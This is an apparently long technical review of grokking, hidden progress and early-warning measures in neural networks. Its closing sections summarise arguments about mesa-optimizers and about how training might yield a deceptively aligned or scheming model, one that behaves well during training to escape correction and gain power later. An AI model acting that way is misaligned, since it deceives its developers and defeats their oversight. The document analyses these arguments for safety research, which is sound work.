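Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for something like grokking in ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. A model can meet this test on text it hasn't yet seen, so "memorised" here doesn't necessarily mean that the model stored the text, in the way that networks trained on modular addition stored their training examples.

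To measure generalisation, the researchers briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. Test scores generally began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a lot of related text, and mathematics and code required more memorisation than the other two areas. The researchers then paired groups of training texts with similar test questions. Accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the matching text had settled, and the delay was longer for text that the model had learned later.

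Some of the suddenness may come from the method. The researchers grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group was bound to show a rise at about that time. They also used pass-fail scores, which can make steady progress look like a late jump. A delay between a fall in loss on training text and a rise in accuracy on a different test is therefore weaker evidence of grokking than a delay between falls in training loss and test loss on the same task.

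OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Li and colleagues tracked two properties of these routes on text the model had already memorised:

- **Pathway distance** is the number of changes needed to turn one text's list of experts into another's.
- **Pathway consistency** measures how similar the choice of experts is from one layer to the next within a single text. (The printed formula gives lower values for smoother routes, but the reported results treat higher values as smoother.)

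After the training loss settled, different texts began to share more of their routes, and the routes became smoother. In the final layer, however, the routes grew further apart. As in the small networks, the model's internal organisation kept changing while the loss on the same examples barely moved.

Both measures tracked test accuracy closely. Across the four areas, the correlation with accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 for pathway distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. For training loss it ranged from −0.07 to 0.79, although a useful loss measure should correlate negatively with accuracy. But these figures come from at most ten checkpoints, all taken after accuracy had begun to rise steadily. Any quantity that changed steadily during that period, including the number of training steps, would correlate strongly with accuracy. The results show that routing and performance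 improved over the same period, but not that routing caused the improvement in performance or could have predicted when it would start.

### What has carried over from small networks

Language models provide good evidence for some of the findings from small networks, but the findings about how circuits grow and compete remain mostly untested in them:

| Finding in small networks | Evidence in language models |
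|---|---|
| Jumps under continuous scores | Good, for single prompts and tokens |
| A smooth average made of separate jumps | Good for tokens in models of up to 6 billion weights; for grammatical skills, only in a small model |
| Attention patterns as the slow part | Direct, but only for a few prompts in Pythia models |
| Better test results after training loss settles | Suggestive, from one 7-billion-weight model and from grammar tests on much smaller ones |
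| A circuit that works before the jump but is masked by memorised answers | Assumed |
| Weight decay replacing memorised answers with a general circuit | Assumed |
| Each part of a circuit lowering the objective as it appears | Untested |

The two assumed findings may not generalise well to pre-training, because both depend on a fixed set of examples that the network has already memorised. Networks that learn parity or binary addition from fresh examples are probably a closer comparison. In those networks, a growing mechanism stays hidden only because it barely changes the loss at first.

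In a language model, averaging would make that effect even harder to detect. Suppose a planner helps with one token in 100,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 5, a very large improvement. The average loss would fall by only 0.00005. A developer watching the overall loss curve would miss both the planner's gradual growth and the jump when it began to work.

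## Whether hidden progress gives advance warning, and whether some jumps are abrupt inside

Researchers derive most progress measures by analyzing a fully trained network, so the measures can explain a jump afterward but can't easily predict one. Restricted loss, for example, depends on the key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified in the trained network. Each network learns its own frequencies, so a developer partway through a new run would not know which ones to keep when calculating the loss. Nanda and colleagues write that they "lack a general notion of criticality" for predicting when a jump will happen.

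Some measures avoid this problem but still give no warning. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies arithmetic modulo a prime and measures the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers. Anyone can compute this distance at any checkpoint, but it changes almost exactly when the test loss does, not earlier.

A useful alarm needs a long enough lead time, which is the number of training steps between the alarm and the jump. It also needs a low false-alarm rate, which is the share of jump-free runs in which the alarm goes off. Many studies report only the lead time.

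### A jump with almost no early sign

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang) describes a task on which the standard measures give almost no advance warning. The network must classify pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 47 by whether the two numbers have the same parity. It trains on 267 distinct pairs and fits them within a few hundred epochs, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stays at chance for thousands more.

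The right answers form a checkerboard over the 48 by 48 table of pairs, so restricted loss here is computed from only the checkerboard part of the network's output. In the four runs that Lin and Wang checked, it gave only about 50 epochs of warning. Neither the distance the weights had moved nor the share of activity in the last hidden layer that followed the checkerboard gave useful warning.

This is good evidence that early growth can be hard to detect, even for someone who knows the solution, but it doesn't prove that the mechanism appeared abruptly. A component that grows exponentially from a tiny value also looks like zero for a long time, as the product did in the two-weight model. The useful computation may also have begun in earlier layers, in a form that these measures miss.

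### Pulses of weight decay

Lin and Wang therefore disturbed the training slightly instead, to see how the jump moved. They saved the complete training state every 25 epochs along the plateau. From each saved state they started ten new branches, raised or lowered the weight decay by 0.05 to 0.25 for 500 epochs, and then restored it. The normal weight decay was 5, so even the largest change was only 5 per cent. They then measured how much earlier or later each branch generalised than the undisturbed run.

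They repeated this for sparse parity and modular addition, with normal weight decays of 1.5 and 2. In total, they used 70 undisturbed runs and 239,260 branches.

Early in the plateau, the size and direction of a weight-decay pulse had no consistent relation to its effect. Later, larger increases in weight decay made the network generalise earlier, and larger decreases made it generalise later. In one parity-matching run, this pattern appeared between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, when test accuracy was still at the level of guessing and about 4,000 epochs before it reached 90 per cent. All three tasks showed the same change.

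Lin and Wang also tested whether a pulse changed which solution the network reached. They took the weights of the undisturbed run, $\theta_A$, and of a branch, $\theta_B$, at the moment each first reached 95 per cent test accuracy. They then measured the test loss $L$ along the straight line between them:

$$B=\max_{0\le s\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-s)\theta_A+s\theta_B\big)-(1-s)L(\theta_A)-sL(\theta_B)\Big]$$

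If $B$ is large, a region of high loss separates the two solutions along that line, and if it is near zero, the loss stays low all the way along. The barrier was often large for early pulses but shrank towards zero for later ones. In parity matching it dropped at about the time the effects became ordered, while in modular addition it was low well before that.

So the outcome seems to be settled in two stages. At first, a small disturbance can send the network to a different solution, but later it changes only when the network reaches the same one. Lin and Wang compare this to a ball rolling down a valley that gets deeper and narrower. A late pulse also leaves less time for the weights to drift apart, which could shrink the barrier by itself. To check this, they compared pulses only 500 epochs apart in three runs and followed the branches for several thousand epochs. The branches with the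 earlier pulse moved away from the undisturbed run, while those with the later pulse largely followed it, so the shorter remaining time is probably not the main reason the barrier shrinks.

In parity matching, the total size of the weights stayed within about 4 per cent of its starting value during the plateau. Slow shrinking of the weights therefore can't explain the order of the effects, although weight decay was already influencing the timing.

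This experiment shows that a hidden change happens long before the jump, but it can't give advance warning, because the effect of a pulse is known only once the branches have generalised, and by then the jump has happened. The method also can't produce a false-alarm rate, because a run that never generalises has no jump for a pulse to move.

The parity-matching runs were also unusual. Of 1,000 runs, only 177 reached 95 per cent test accuracy, and 105 of these had a long plateau followed by a sharp rise. Lin and Wang analysed the first 30. They selected the 24 sparse-parity runs from 508 in a similar way. They analysed all 16 modular-addition runs, which gave the most consistent results.

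### Measures that need no knowledge of the solution

Other researchers have looked for signs that don't depend on knowing the algorithm. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures how well a network's second-to-last layer separates unseen examples with different answers:

$$\text{ILDR}=\frac{\text{mean squared distance between class centres}}{\text{mean squared distance of examples from their own class centre}}$$

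The alarm goes off when this ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, it did so 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy reached 95 per cent, with an average lead of 950 steps. Some lead is plausible, since Chou and colleagues also found that classes were separating before grokking. In single runs under other conditions, the lead varied much more:

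| Task | Step of the jump | Lead in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 4,400 | 400 |
| Division modulo 97 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Permutations of five objects | 20,200 | 14,800 |
| Modular arithmetic, 20% of the table for training | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| The same, 30% | 3,800 | 500 |
| The same, 40% | 3,000 | −500 |
| The same, 50% | 3,100 | 0 |

Golwala explains the last two rows by suggesting that, with plenty of data, the classes separate at the same time as the network generalises. But the alarm takes its baseline at step 3,000 and can't go off before then, so these two runs couldn't have shown a useful lead anyway.

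The average lead also makes the warning look earlier than it was. In another five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7, 32, 35, 37 and 99 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. The alarm therefore seems to have come near the start of the visible rise, with accuracy already climbing during much of the lead. Golwala reports no control runs in which the network was unable to generalise, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

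*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) introduces local complexity, a measure that can be computed without knowing the right answers. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and the network is linear wherever no neuron switches. Local complexity is roughly the number of neurons that switch within a small neighbourhood of an input. During training, it usually falls at first, rises while the network fits its training data, and then falls again as the switching points move towards the boundaries between classes.

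Humayun and colleagues report that this second fall always came before delayed generalisation or delayed robustness (late improvement on inputs altered to fool the network). They tested image networks, a language model trained on Shakespeare, and a transformer trained on modular addition, a much wider range than most studies of grokking cover. The team does not give a rule for when to raise an alarm, or report lead times or a false-alarm rate.

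Their own results suggest that treating the second fall as a warning would produce false alarms. The fall also occurred in networks trained on randomly labelled digits, where there is no general rule to learn. A weaker fall occurred in an image network that showed no delayed robustness and used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's signals.

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) measure false alarms. They record how much probability a network gives to the right answer on each of 100 training examples, and fit a linear rule to how these probabilities change over a short window. The alarm goes off when the rule fits ten times worse than usual in two consecutive windows.

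On modular addition, the alarm caught four of the five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also went off in six of the twelve that didn't, so six of its ten alarms were false. A more sensitive setting caught all five but went off in 92 per cent of the runs that didn't grok. On another group of random seeds, the original setting produced almost no alarms and caught none of the runs that grokked.

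Very early signals have a different weakness. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, takes two batches of examples and compares the weights after training on them in either order. The difference reflects how sharply the loss surface curves. It rose before the jump in all 15 grokking runs on a bracket-counting task and in 11 of 12 on a task of turning commands into actions. (In the other run, it gave no usable signal.)

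In the slowest runs, the signal preceded the jump by 90 to 97 per cent of the training time. A signal that early is little help in predicting when the jump will come unless one knows how the lead depends on the length of the run. Xu fits a formula for this, but on the command task it gives a lead longer than the run itself for runs over about 39,000 steps. These counts also cover only runs that grokked, so they provide no false-alarm rate.

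### Forecasting a jump from a known precursor

The best evidence for advance warning comes from induction heads, which can copy only once another head marks each symbol with the one before it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used the growth of this marking head to predict when copying would appear.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The marking head passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs passed it in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, because it detected the drop in loss as it was happening.

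To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on text with no repetition, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm. The marks did not form in the ten networks trained without repetition, so in this language they grew only where the search could use them, which fits the amplification account.

Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. The jump fell within the rule's 300-step forecast window in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

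The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous symbol was useful even without copying. The marking head then formed in all ten networks that could not learn to copy, and all ten set off the alarm. An alarm that also required a slight improvement in copying gave no false alarms in this language. A part that is useful for something else can form early, but its appearance is then weaker evidence that the rest of the mechanism will follow.

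The fixed 975-step lead also failed when the learning rate or batch size changed. The time from alarm to jump was closer to a constant fraction of the run, so under a new rule the jump should come at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This rule was right in all five runs of a further test, but it is less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a window of about 1,400 steps, nearly as wide as the range of jump times in the original 30 runs.

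Howe had less success with grokking. On algorithmic tasks, no alarm could keep false alarms to 5 per cent, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful ones did before their jump. On handwritten digits, an alarm that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, but the lead collapsed when Howe fitted the alarm to ordinary runs and applied it to runs with altered training. Two other alarms still gave advance warning after the same change. One, which only probed the contents of the network's internal representation, kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, though such a probe is prone to false alarms when failed runs resemble successful ones. The other added a condition on the size of the weights, taken from earlier experiments instead of fitted to these runs, and kept a lead of 12,400 steps. That condition depended on knowing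 how the mechanism works. For an unfamiliar ability in a large model, researchers would first have to work out the mechanism and find a precursor.

### Grokking as a phase transition

Some physicists describe grokking as a first-order phase transition, like the condensation of water vapour. On this view, the network has two stable states, and the second doesn't grow smoothly out of the first. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) derive such a transition mathematically in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*.

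They add random noise to gradient descent and train until the distribution of the weights stops changing, a state called equilibrium. In their first model, a two-layer network learns a target that has a linear and a cubic part, both depending on one hidden direction in the input. Let $\Phi$ measure how far a neuron's incoming weights point along that direction. When the network is large, the probability of finding a neuron at $\Phi$ is approximately

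$$P(\Phi)\propto e^{-d\,S(\Phi)},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $S$ is a curve whose shape stays the same as the network grows. Neurons gather at the lowest points of this curve.

With little data or a lot of noise, the lowest point is at $\Phi=0$, where a neuron has learned nothing about the hidden direction. More data or less noise lowers two other valleys, near $\Phi=1$ and $\Phi=-1$. At a critical value, they become as deep as the valley at zero, and some neurons move into them. Before that, if a valley is 0.1 higher than the one at zero, a neuron is only about $e^{-15}$ (one in three million) times as likely to be there when $d$ is 150. When $d$ is 15, the factor is about one in five. The transition is therefore perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite size, in which the inputs, neurons, data and noise all change together in fixed proportions. In experiments with 200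 networks at each size, the transition became sharper as the networks grew.

Rubin and colleagues find a similar transition for modular addition, where the new valleys correspond to waves. This supports the idea that a learned feature can be a separate state, but it doesn't show that training reaches that state abruptly, because the transition happens as the amount of data, the noise or the width changes, not as training goes on. They also replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which, as they acknowledge, removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. However, they report that the same features also form with finite data sets that do show the gap.

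Even in their theory, the network as a whole can change gradually while each neuron changes abruptly. Just past the critical value there is a mixed phase, in which some neurons have specialised and others haven't, like droplets in vapour. For modular addition, they calculate that the error falls by about 30 per cent over this phase.

The theory fits ungrokking well, since in ungrokking, too, the network's final solution changed sharply with the amount of data. But hidden progress concerns how a network changes during training, and that result covers only the final solution.

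### Telling a barrier from a slow slope

Gradient descent with very small steps can't climb the barrier between two valleys in the loss. This barrier separates the state before the jump from the state after it, unlike the barriers that Lin and Wang measured between two finished solutions. According to *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the logarithm of the waiting time to cross by chance is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate.

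A barrier and a slow slope can produce the same flat curve, but they should respond differently to experiments:

| Experiment | If there is a barrier | If there is a slow slope |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from one plateau checkpoint with different random batches | The jump comes at very different times | The jump comes at similar times |
| Use all the training data at every step | No jump, unless something else disturbs the weights | The jump still comes |
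| Double a batch size that is already large | The wait becomes many times longer | The wait hardly changes |
| Measure the mechanism during the plateau | It fluctuates around a fixed level | It keeps growing |

A barrier would also contradict stepwise payoff, because the first part of the way out would raise the training objective.

Most of the evidence from small networks suggests that they move steadily down a slope before the jump, rather than waiting for a random disturbance to set it off. The modular-addition transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied and all the networks in the weight-decay experiments grokked even though they used all their training data at every step, so there was no noise from sampling batches. Instabilities in the optimiser might have supplied some disturbance instead, but in modular addition the circuit also grew in one direction for thousands of epochs. Parity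 networks with the same starting weights had similar loss curves when they trained on different examples. Late weight-decay pulses moved the jump in proportion to their size, as one would expect on a slope. The evidence is less clear for the early part of the plateau in those experiments, where the pulses' effects had no order.

A barrier is more plausible in the semi-grokking run that stayed at an intermediate accuracy for 10 million epochs before it suddenly generalised fully. Restarting the run several times from the middle of that stretch would be a good test.

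Researchers can also test for a phase transition by changing the size of the problem, since a smooth crossover would not keep getting sharper as the system grows. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) uses this test to rule out a smooth crossover. It treats whether the transition is first-order as a separate question, because a long delay and a sharp change don't settle it. It also mentions a rival account in which the network relaxes slowly, like glass, without a phase transition.

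### Early growth, payoff and warning in each case

In this table, "not shown" means that researchers looked and found no clear evidence, or that the evidence points the other way.

| Case | Early growth | Stepwise payoff | Advance warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity | Shown | Not shown: the hidden inputs help only together | Untested as an alarm |
| Staircase functions | Shown, one term at a time | Shown for each term | Untested |
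| Modular addition | Shown | Shown for whole frequencies, untested for the parts within them | Not shown: false alarms are frequent or unmeasured |
| Binary addition and breadth-first search | Shown for the information the network needs | Untested | Untested |
| Parity matching | Not shown | Untested | Not shown |
| Induction heads in small transformers | Shown | Untested for weak early versions | Shown, with a known precursor |
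| Handwritten digits with large starting weights | Not shown | Untested | Shown, and some alarms kept their lead under altered training |
| Single prompts in Pythia language models | Untested | Untested | Untested |

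## The argument over assembling a planner by small steps

Enough training might produce a planner, because planning helps with many tasks. But gradient descent would have to build it through small changes to the weights, and an unfinished planner may be no better than none. AI safety researchers disagree about how serious an obstacle this is.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A planner built by training is one example. The definition concerns a network's internal mechanism, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists*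 (2026), a mesa-optimizer can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, even one that only predicts the next word.

### Ideal predictors and gradient descent

Some arguments for expecting goal-directed reasoners start from a theoretical predictor based on every possible computer program. It uses the Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and predicts by a weighted vote among the programs that reproduce the data so far. The weight doesn't depend on running time, so a program 10 bits shorter than another gets about 1,000 times the weight even if it takes a billion times as long to run.

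Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that agents could end up controlling some of these predictions. Mark Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a short program can simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. If the beings realised that someone might use their universe's output to make predictions, they could predict accurately for a while and then give answers that served their aims. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes might be enough to specify such a universe. Any program that reproduces the observations behind an important decision would need at least a million bytes, so the universe would add little to its length. Researchers dispute this argument even for the ideal predictor. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives it some credence but still expresses many reservations.

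Gradient descent can only adjust one network's weights a little at a time, so it doesn't choose among all programs. The network also has a fixed number of layers, so it can't simulate a universe, even if a program for doing so would be short. Therefore, even if the simplest good predictor contains a goal-directed reasoner, gradient descent might not produce one.

This objection works well against simulated universes. It is weaker against the more general idea that a learner with poor built-in assumptions may do best by learning an inner reasoner with better ones. Christiano also applies this idea to neural networks. Such a reasoner might be small enough to fit in a network, in which case it matters whether training can produce it.

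Hubinger and colleagues call this the question of reachability. Local search can find a mechanism only if performance improves at nearly every step along some path to it. This requirement is less strict the better training is at escaping local optima. They suspect that reachability matters a lot when the mechanism is itself a search algorithm, since much of the algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves.

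### The case against a gradual route

A planner needs a source of options, a model that predicts the result of each option, an evaluation that scores those results, and a rule that chooses an option based on the scores. In a chess program, these would be a list of legal moves, the position after each move, a score for each position, and a rule for playing the move with the highest score. If any one part is missing, the program can't use the other three to choose a better move by looking ahead. There would then seem to be no reason for training to produce the first three before the fourth exists.

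Search also takes up computation that the network could use for direct rules, which go straight from a situation to an action. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that search looks natural to us because human programmers prefer short programs, and a search is often the shortest program that solves a problem. Gradient descent tunes a network with a fixed amount of computation, such as 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If the network divides that computation among 20 candidates, each gets at most a twentieth of it.

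Hubinger and colleagues similarly expect a penalty on computing time to discourage search, and a penalty on the algorithm's description length to encourage it. Weight decay is a different kind of penalty. In modular addition, it favoured one reusable computation over thousands of stored answers. But that computation is a fixed formula that doesn't predict the results of actions, so the experiment doesn't show that weight decay favours planning over direct rules.

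A network is also likely to learn many direct rules before any search works, because a rule such as "take an undefended piece" helps as soon as it forms. These rules leave less error for a planner to correct. In the product model, each part grows in proportion to the remaining error, so if direct rules have already removed 90 per cent of the error, a planner's parts grow a tenth as fast.

Vendrov accepts some limits to the argument about computation. It covers only mechanisms that evaluate several candidates, and a network could pursue a goal without doing so, much as a thermostat does. Search might also work better on tasks with few shortcuts, such as solving randomly generated mazes. A commenter on the post suggests that networks would learn many direct rules and use them to search more efficiently. This seems plausible, and it weakens the objection, because a network with good rules for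 proposing moves may need to compare only two or three moves.

### The case for a gradual route

Direct rules work less well when a task has many different situations. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the range of behaviours still under consideration, and the task has $N$ situations that each need a different behaviour. Building a search that adds $x$ bits in every situation uses up $f(x)$ of the training budget. Each situation then gets

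$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits, and a search takes 300 bits to build and adds 20 bits per situation. With 10 situations, direct rules alone give 100 bits per situation, and building the search lowers this to 90. With 100 situations, direct rules alone give 10 bits per situation, and building the search raises this to 27. Building the search helps once $N$ exceeds $f(x)/x$, which is 15 here.

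The formula probably exaggerates the advantage of search, because real situations have a lot in common and one direct rule can cover many of them. It also compares finished networks, so it can't show whether small steps lead from one to the other. To find that out, we need to know how much each part helps before the planner is complete.

| Part | Possible use without the rest of the planner |
|---|---|
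| Source of options | Ranking several likely actions or next words |
| Model of consequences | Predicting what comes next in a game or a text |
| Evaluation | Judging whether the current situation is good or bad |
| Choice | Deciding between answers that different direct rules suggest |

Of the four parts, the model of consequences is the most clearly useful on its own. The connections between the parts are more of a problem. To plan, the network must apply its model to actions it hasn't taken and pass the results to the evaluation. A network could have all four parts for other reasons and still lack these connections.

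However, even a very shallow search can help. Suppose a network must open one of four doors, and one of them hides a prize. Guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If the network can work out what is behind one door before it chooses, it can open that door if the prize is there and otherwise guess among the other three. This raises its success rate to 50 per cent. Checking a second door raises it to 75 per cent, and checking a third raises it to 100. Each check adds 25 percentage points, so the search can grow one option at a time.

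The parts may also work unreliably at first. Let $m$ be the average number of doors the network checks, up to three. Let $r$, $e$ and $c$ be the chances that the prediction, the evaluation and the choice work, and suppose that they fail independently and that any failure leaves the network guessing. The improvement over guessing is then

$$\frac{m\,r\,e\,c}{4}.$$

As critics of a gradual route argue, if any of the four parts is zero, the others are useless. But if all four are slightly above zero, improving any one of them helps a little. With all four at 0.1, a small improvement in one part adds only 0.0025 percentage points to overall performance. If other tasks have already raised prediction and evaluation to 0.9, the same improvement in one of the two parts still at 0.1 adds 0.2 points, about 80 times as much.

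Search can deepen in a similar way, because a network that can predict the result of one move can apply the same model to that result. This requires more layers or a way to carry intermediate results forward. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect mesa-optimizers to be more likely in networks that can store information from one step to the next. A language model that writes out its reasoning can also carry results forward, since it can read what it has already written.

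### An illustration with four parts

The product model roughly illustrates how much it could matter for each part to lower the loss on its own. The strengths are chosen for simplicity rather than measured in a planner. In the first row of the table, four parts lower the loss only through their product. In the second, two of them are already at full strength and stay there. In the third, a quarter of the loss depends on each part alone, through the term $\frac18(1-w_i)^2$.

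| | Growing parts start at 0.1 | Growing parts start at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Four parts that pay only together | 50 | 5,000 |
| The same, with two already built | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Four parts that each pay alone | 7 | 7 |

The first two rows give the time until the product reaches half its target. The third row gives the time until each part reaches 0.84, the strength each part has in the first row when the product reaches half its target.

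When the parts start at 0.01, the wait is about 700 times shorter if each part is useful on its own, and about 1,000 times shorter if two parts are already in place. The parity results show a similar contrast. Finding four inputs among 100 should take about a million steps if they must be found together, but about a hundred if they can be found one at a time. When the parts are useful only together, weight decay can lengthen the wait further by shrinking the weak ones.

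Which side is right therefore depends on how many parts and connections are still missing when planning first starts to help, not on how many parts a finished planner has.

### Planning and goals

Whether training builds a planner is a separate question from what that planner would aim for. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. The network might learn to aim for doors or for red things. Both goals lead to the same actions in every training maze, so the training loss is the same for either one. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two goals would lead the network to different places.

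The two questions also need different experiments. Researchers can test whether a network plans by altering its internal prediction of an action's result and checking whether its choice changes. To find out what it aims for, they need situations in which the possible goals conflict. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives a detailed account of how a network plans when playing the puzzle game Sokoban, but even such an account may not show what the network would pursue outside its training tasks.

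Grokking is somewhat relevant because it shows that weight decay can favor one of two solutions that both fit the training data. In principle, it could favor one goal over another in the same way. But the grokking experiments compared a general rule with memorized answers, and they give no estimate of how much weight a network needs to represent one goal rather than another.

### Small gains and the number of steps

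Two well-known arguments about training start at this later point, with a network that already plans or nearly does, and concern what goal it will end up with. One is in Mark Xu's *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (2020). (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of training with random batches.) A network is deceptively aligned if its goal differs from the one its developers intended but it behaves during training as if it had the intended goal, so that they deploy it without changing its actual goal.

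Mark Xu considers three ways for a planner to reach a very low loss. It could come to value the intended goal itself, come to value whatever its knowledge of the world identifies as the intended goal, or keep a different goal and behave well for strategic reasons. Xu compares them by how much each training step improves performance and how many steps each requires.

Suppose the intended goal is to imitate what humans would say, and the network has learned to say things that humans find reasonable. If the two agree in 99 per cent of cases, only the remaining 1 per cent can push the network towards the intended goal, so progress towards it should slow greatly. Meanwhile, the network keeps learning about the world, including how training works, because this helps it with other predictions. Some of the text it has to predict may be about gradient descent. Mark Xu therefore expects the network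 to learn enough to deceive before it acquires the intended goal.

Mark Xu illustrates this with four quantities that rise from 0 to 1: knowledge of the environment, agreement with the intended goal, accuracy in identifying that goal, and general ability. Deception becomes possible at step 125, well before either route to the intended goal is complete. This result depends on the curves the quantities follow, which Xu chose rather than measured, and Xu presents it only as a rough picture.

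The shrinking gains alone don't favour deception, because both routes can improve results only on the 1 per cent of cases that the network still gets wrong. The argument depends much more on the claim that the network will develop an understanding of its training for other reasons. This claim is reasonable, since parts that are useful elsewhere can form early, as the marking head did in the induction-head experiments.

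The first steps towards deception could also make performance worse. Mark Xu gives the example of a network that learns, from unbalanced data, that answering "cat" usually brings a reward. If it acted on this crude understanding of training, it might do worse than if it followed its existing goal. Gradient descent would then push against early deception, although the network's understanding of training could keep improving for other reasons.

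Developers can also add examples on which the substitute goal and the intended goal disagree, so that correcting the goal would still bring large gains. Mark Xu replies that a deceptive network would do better on these examples too. But a network whose goal concerns only its current training episode would have no reason to deceive to protect that goal for later. Xu is cautiously optimistic about research on such networks.

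The small-network results support one premise of this argument, that learning can continue when the visible gains are tiny. They don't show which of the three routes would be fastest. The estimate that 99 per cent agreement makes progress about 100 times slower is doubtful for real training, because many optimisers rescale their steps, which partly makes up for small gradients.

### The path to a scheming network

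Carlsmith examines similar questions in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the training episode, the period whose results affect its training. It also needs situational awareness, meaning it understands enough about its training to see why scheming would help.

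In the first route that Carlsmith considers, a long-term goal arises for reasons unrelated to scheming. For example, a network rewarded for collecting gold coins might come to want gold coins at any time, not just in the current episode. Once it understands its situation, it may decide that performing well now will let it collect more coins later. Small steps are not a special problem for this route, because the goal doesn't have to form in order to produce scheming. But it is unclear why the goal would be so long-term and ambitious, and Carlsmith regards this as one of the weaker parts of the story. Developers could also give the network chances to sacrifice present coins for future ones before it understands its situation, and train it not to make that trade.

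In the second route, the network understands its training but has a goal that doesn't earn the highest reward. Training then changes it into the nearest kind of network that does. Many different long-term goals could motivate scheming, so one of them may be close to the network's existing goal. But training has already been pushing the network towards the intended goal, so that goal may be close too.

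This route depends heavily on small steps. Suppose an episode lasts one day and a network could act freely only after 1,000 days. Extending the network's concern for the future from one day to two gives it no new reason to scheme, and neither does any further extension short of 1,000 days. These changes don't increase its reward, and may reduce it if the network spends effort on results that training ignores. For this reason, Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could gradually turn a short-term goal into a scheming one.

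The parity experiments are a poor guide to such a case, because the gradient in them favoured the right inputs even while the loss looked flat. In the 1,000-day example, the reward really is flat or slopes the wrong way. Hidden progress requires some slope towards the solution, and the parity results don't show that every plateau has one.

Carlsmith still doesn't rule this route out. Training can change a huge number of weights at once in a large network, and people are bad at judging what small improvements can achieve in such a space. Eyes evolved through small steps, though that can seem impossible. Alternatively, a little scheming may arise by chance among many other motives, and training may then strengthen it because it raises the reward. This would resemble modular addition, where the waves that started out stronger grew faster and won. But even weak scheming would have to raise the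 reward, as the weak waves did have a similar effect.

The network's internal organisation also matters. If its goal is stored separately from the machinery that pursues it, a small change to the goal might redirect all of that machinery. Carlsmith thinks a network may instead be a tangle of habits and short-term aims. Turning it into a schemer would then take changes in many places, while correcting its existing aims might take fewer.

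These arguments assume that the order in which training builds things has a lasting effect. Evidence from small networks is mixed. The waves a network uses for modular addition depend on its starting weights, but ungrokking shows that later training can remove a mechanism that works perfectly. A schemer might try to prevent such changes, while the networks in the grokking experiments could not. Carlsmith considers the need for small steps a relatively strong objection to the second route, but remains worried about both routes.

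### Which premises the grokking evidence supports

An argument from grokking to a hidden planner needs several premises, and the experiments support only the first two in the table.

| Premise | Evidence from small networks |
|---|---|
| A mechanism can grow while the usual score stays flat | Good, across several tasks |
| Gradient descent can build parts that help only together | Good, for mechanisms with a few such parts |
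| The steps towards a planner lower the training objective | None directly, since this depends on the task and on which parts already exist |
| Training would favour a planner over direct rules | None, since the comparisons were mostly with stored answers |
| The planner would have a particular goal | None |

The second premise matters most for the dispute. The marks and the search in an induction circuit are useless without each other, but ordinary training builds both. So the fact that a planner's parts depend on one another doesn't prove that gradient descent can't build it. The experiments give much less support to the opposite conclusion, that training will build a planner, because they used tasks that small networks could solve with a few parts. Researchers also mostly studied tasks and settings in which training had succeeded, so we can't infer from the results how often training fails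 to find a useful mechanism.

### What hidden progress means for warning signs

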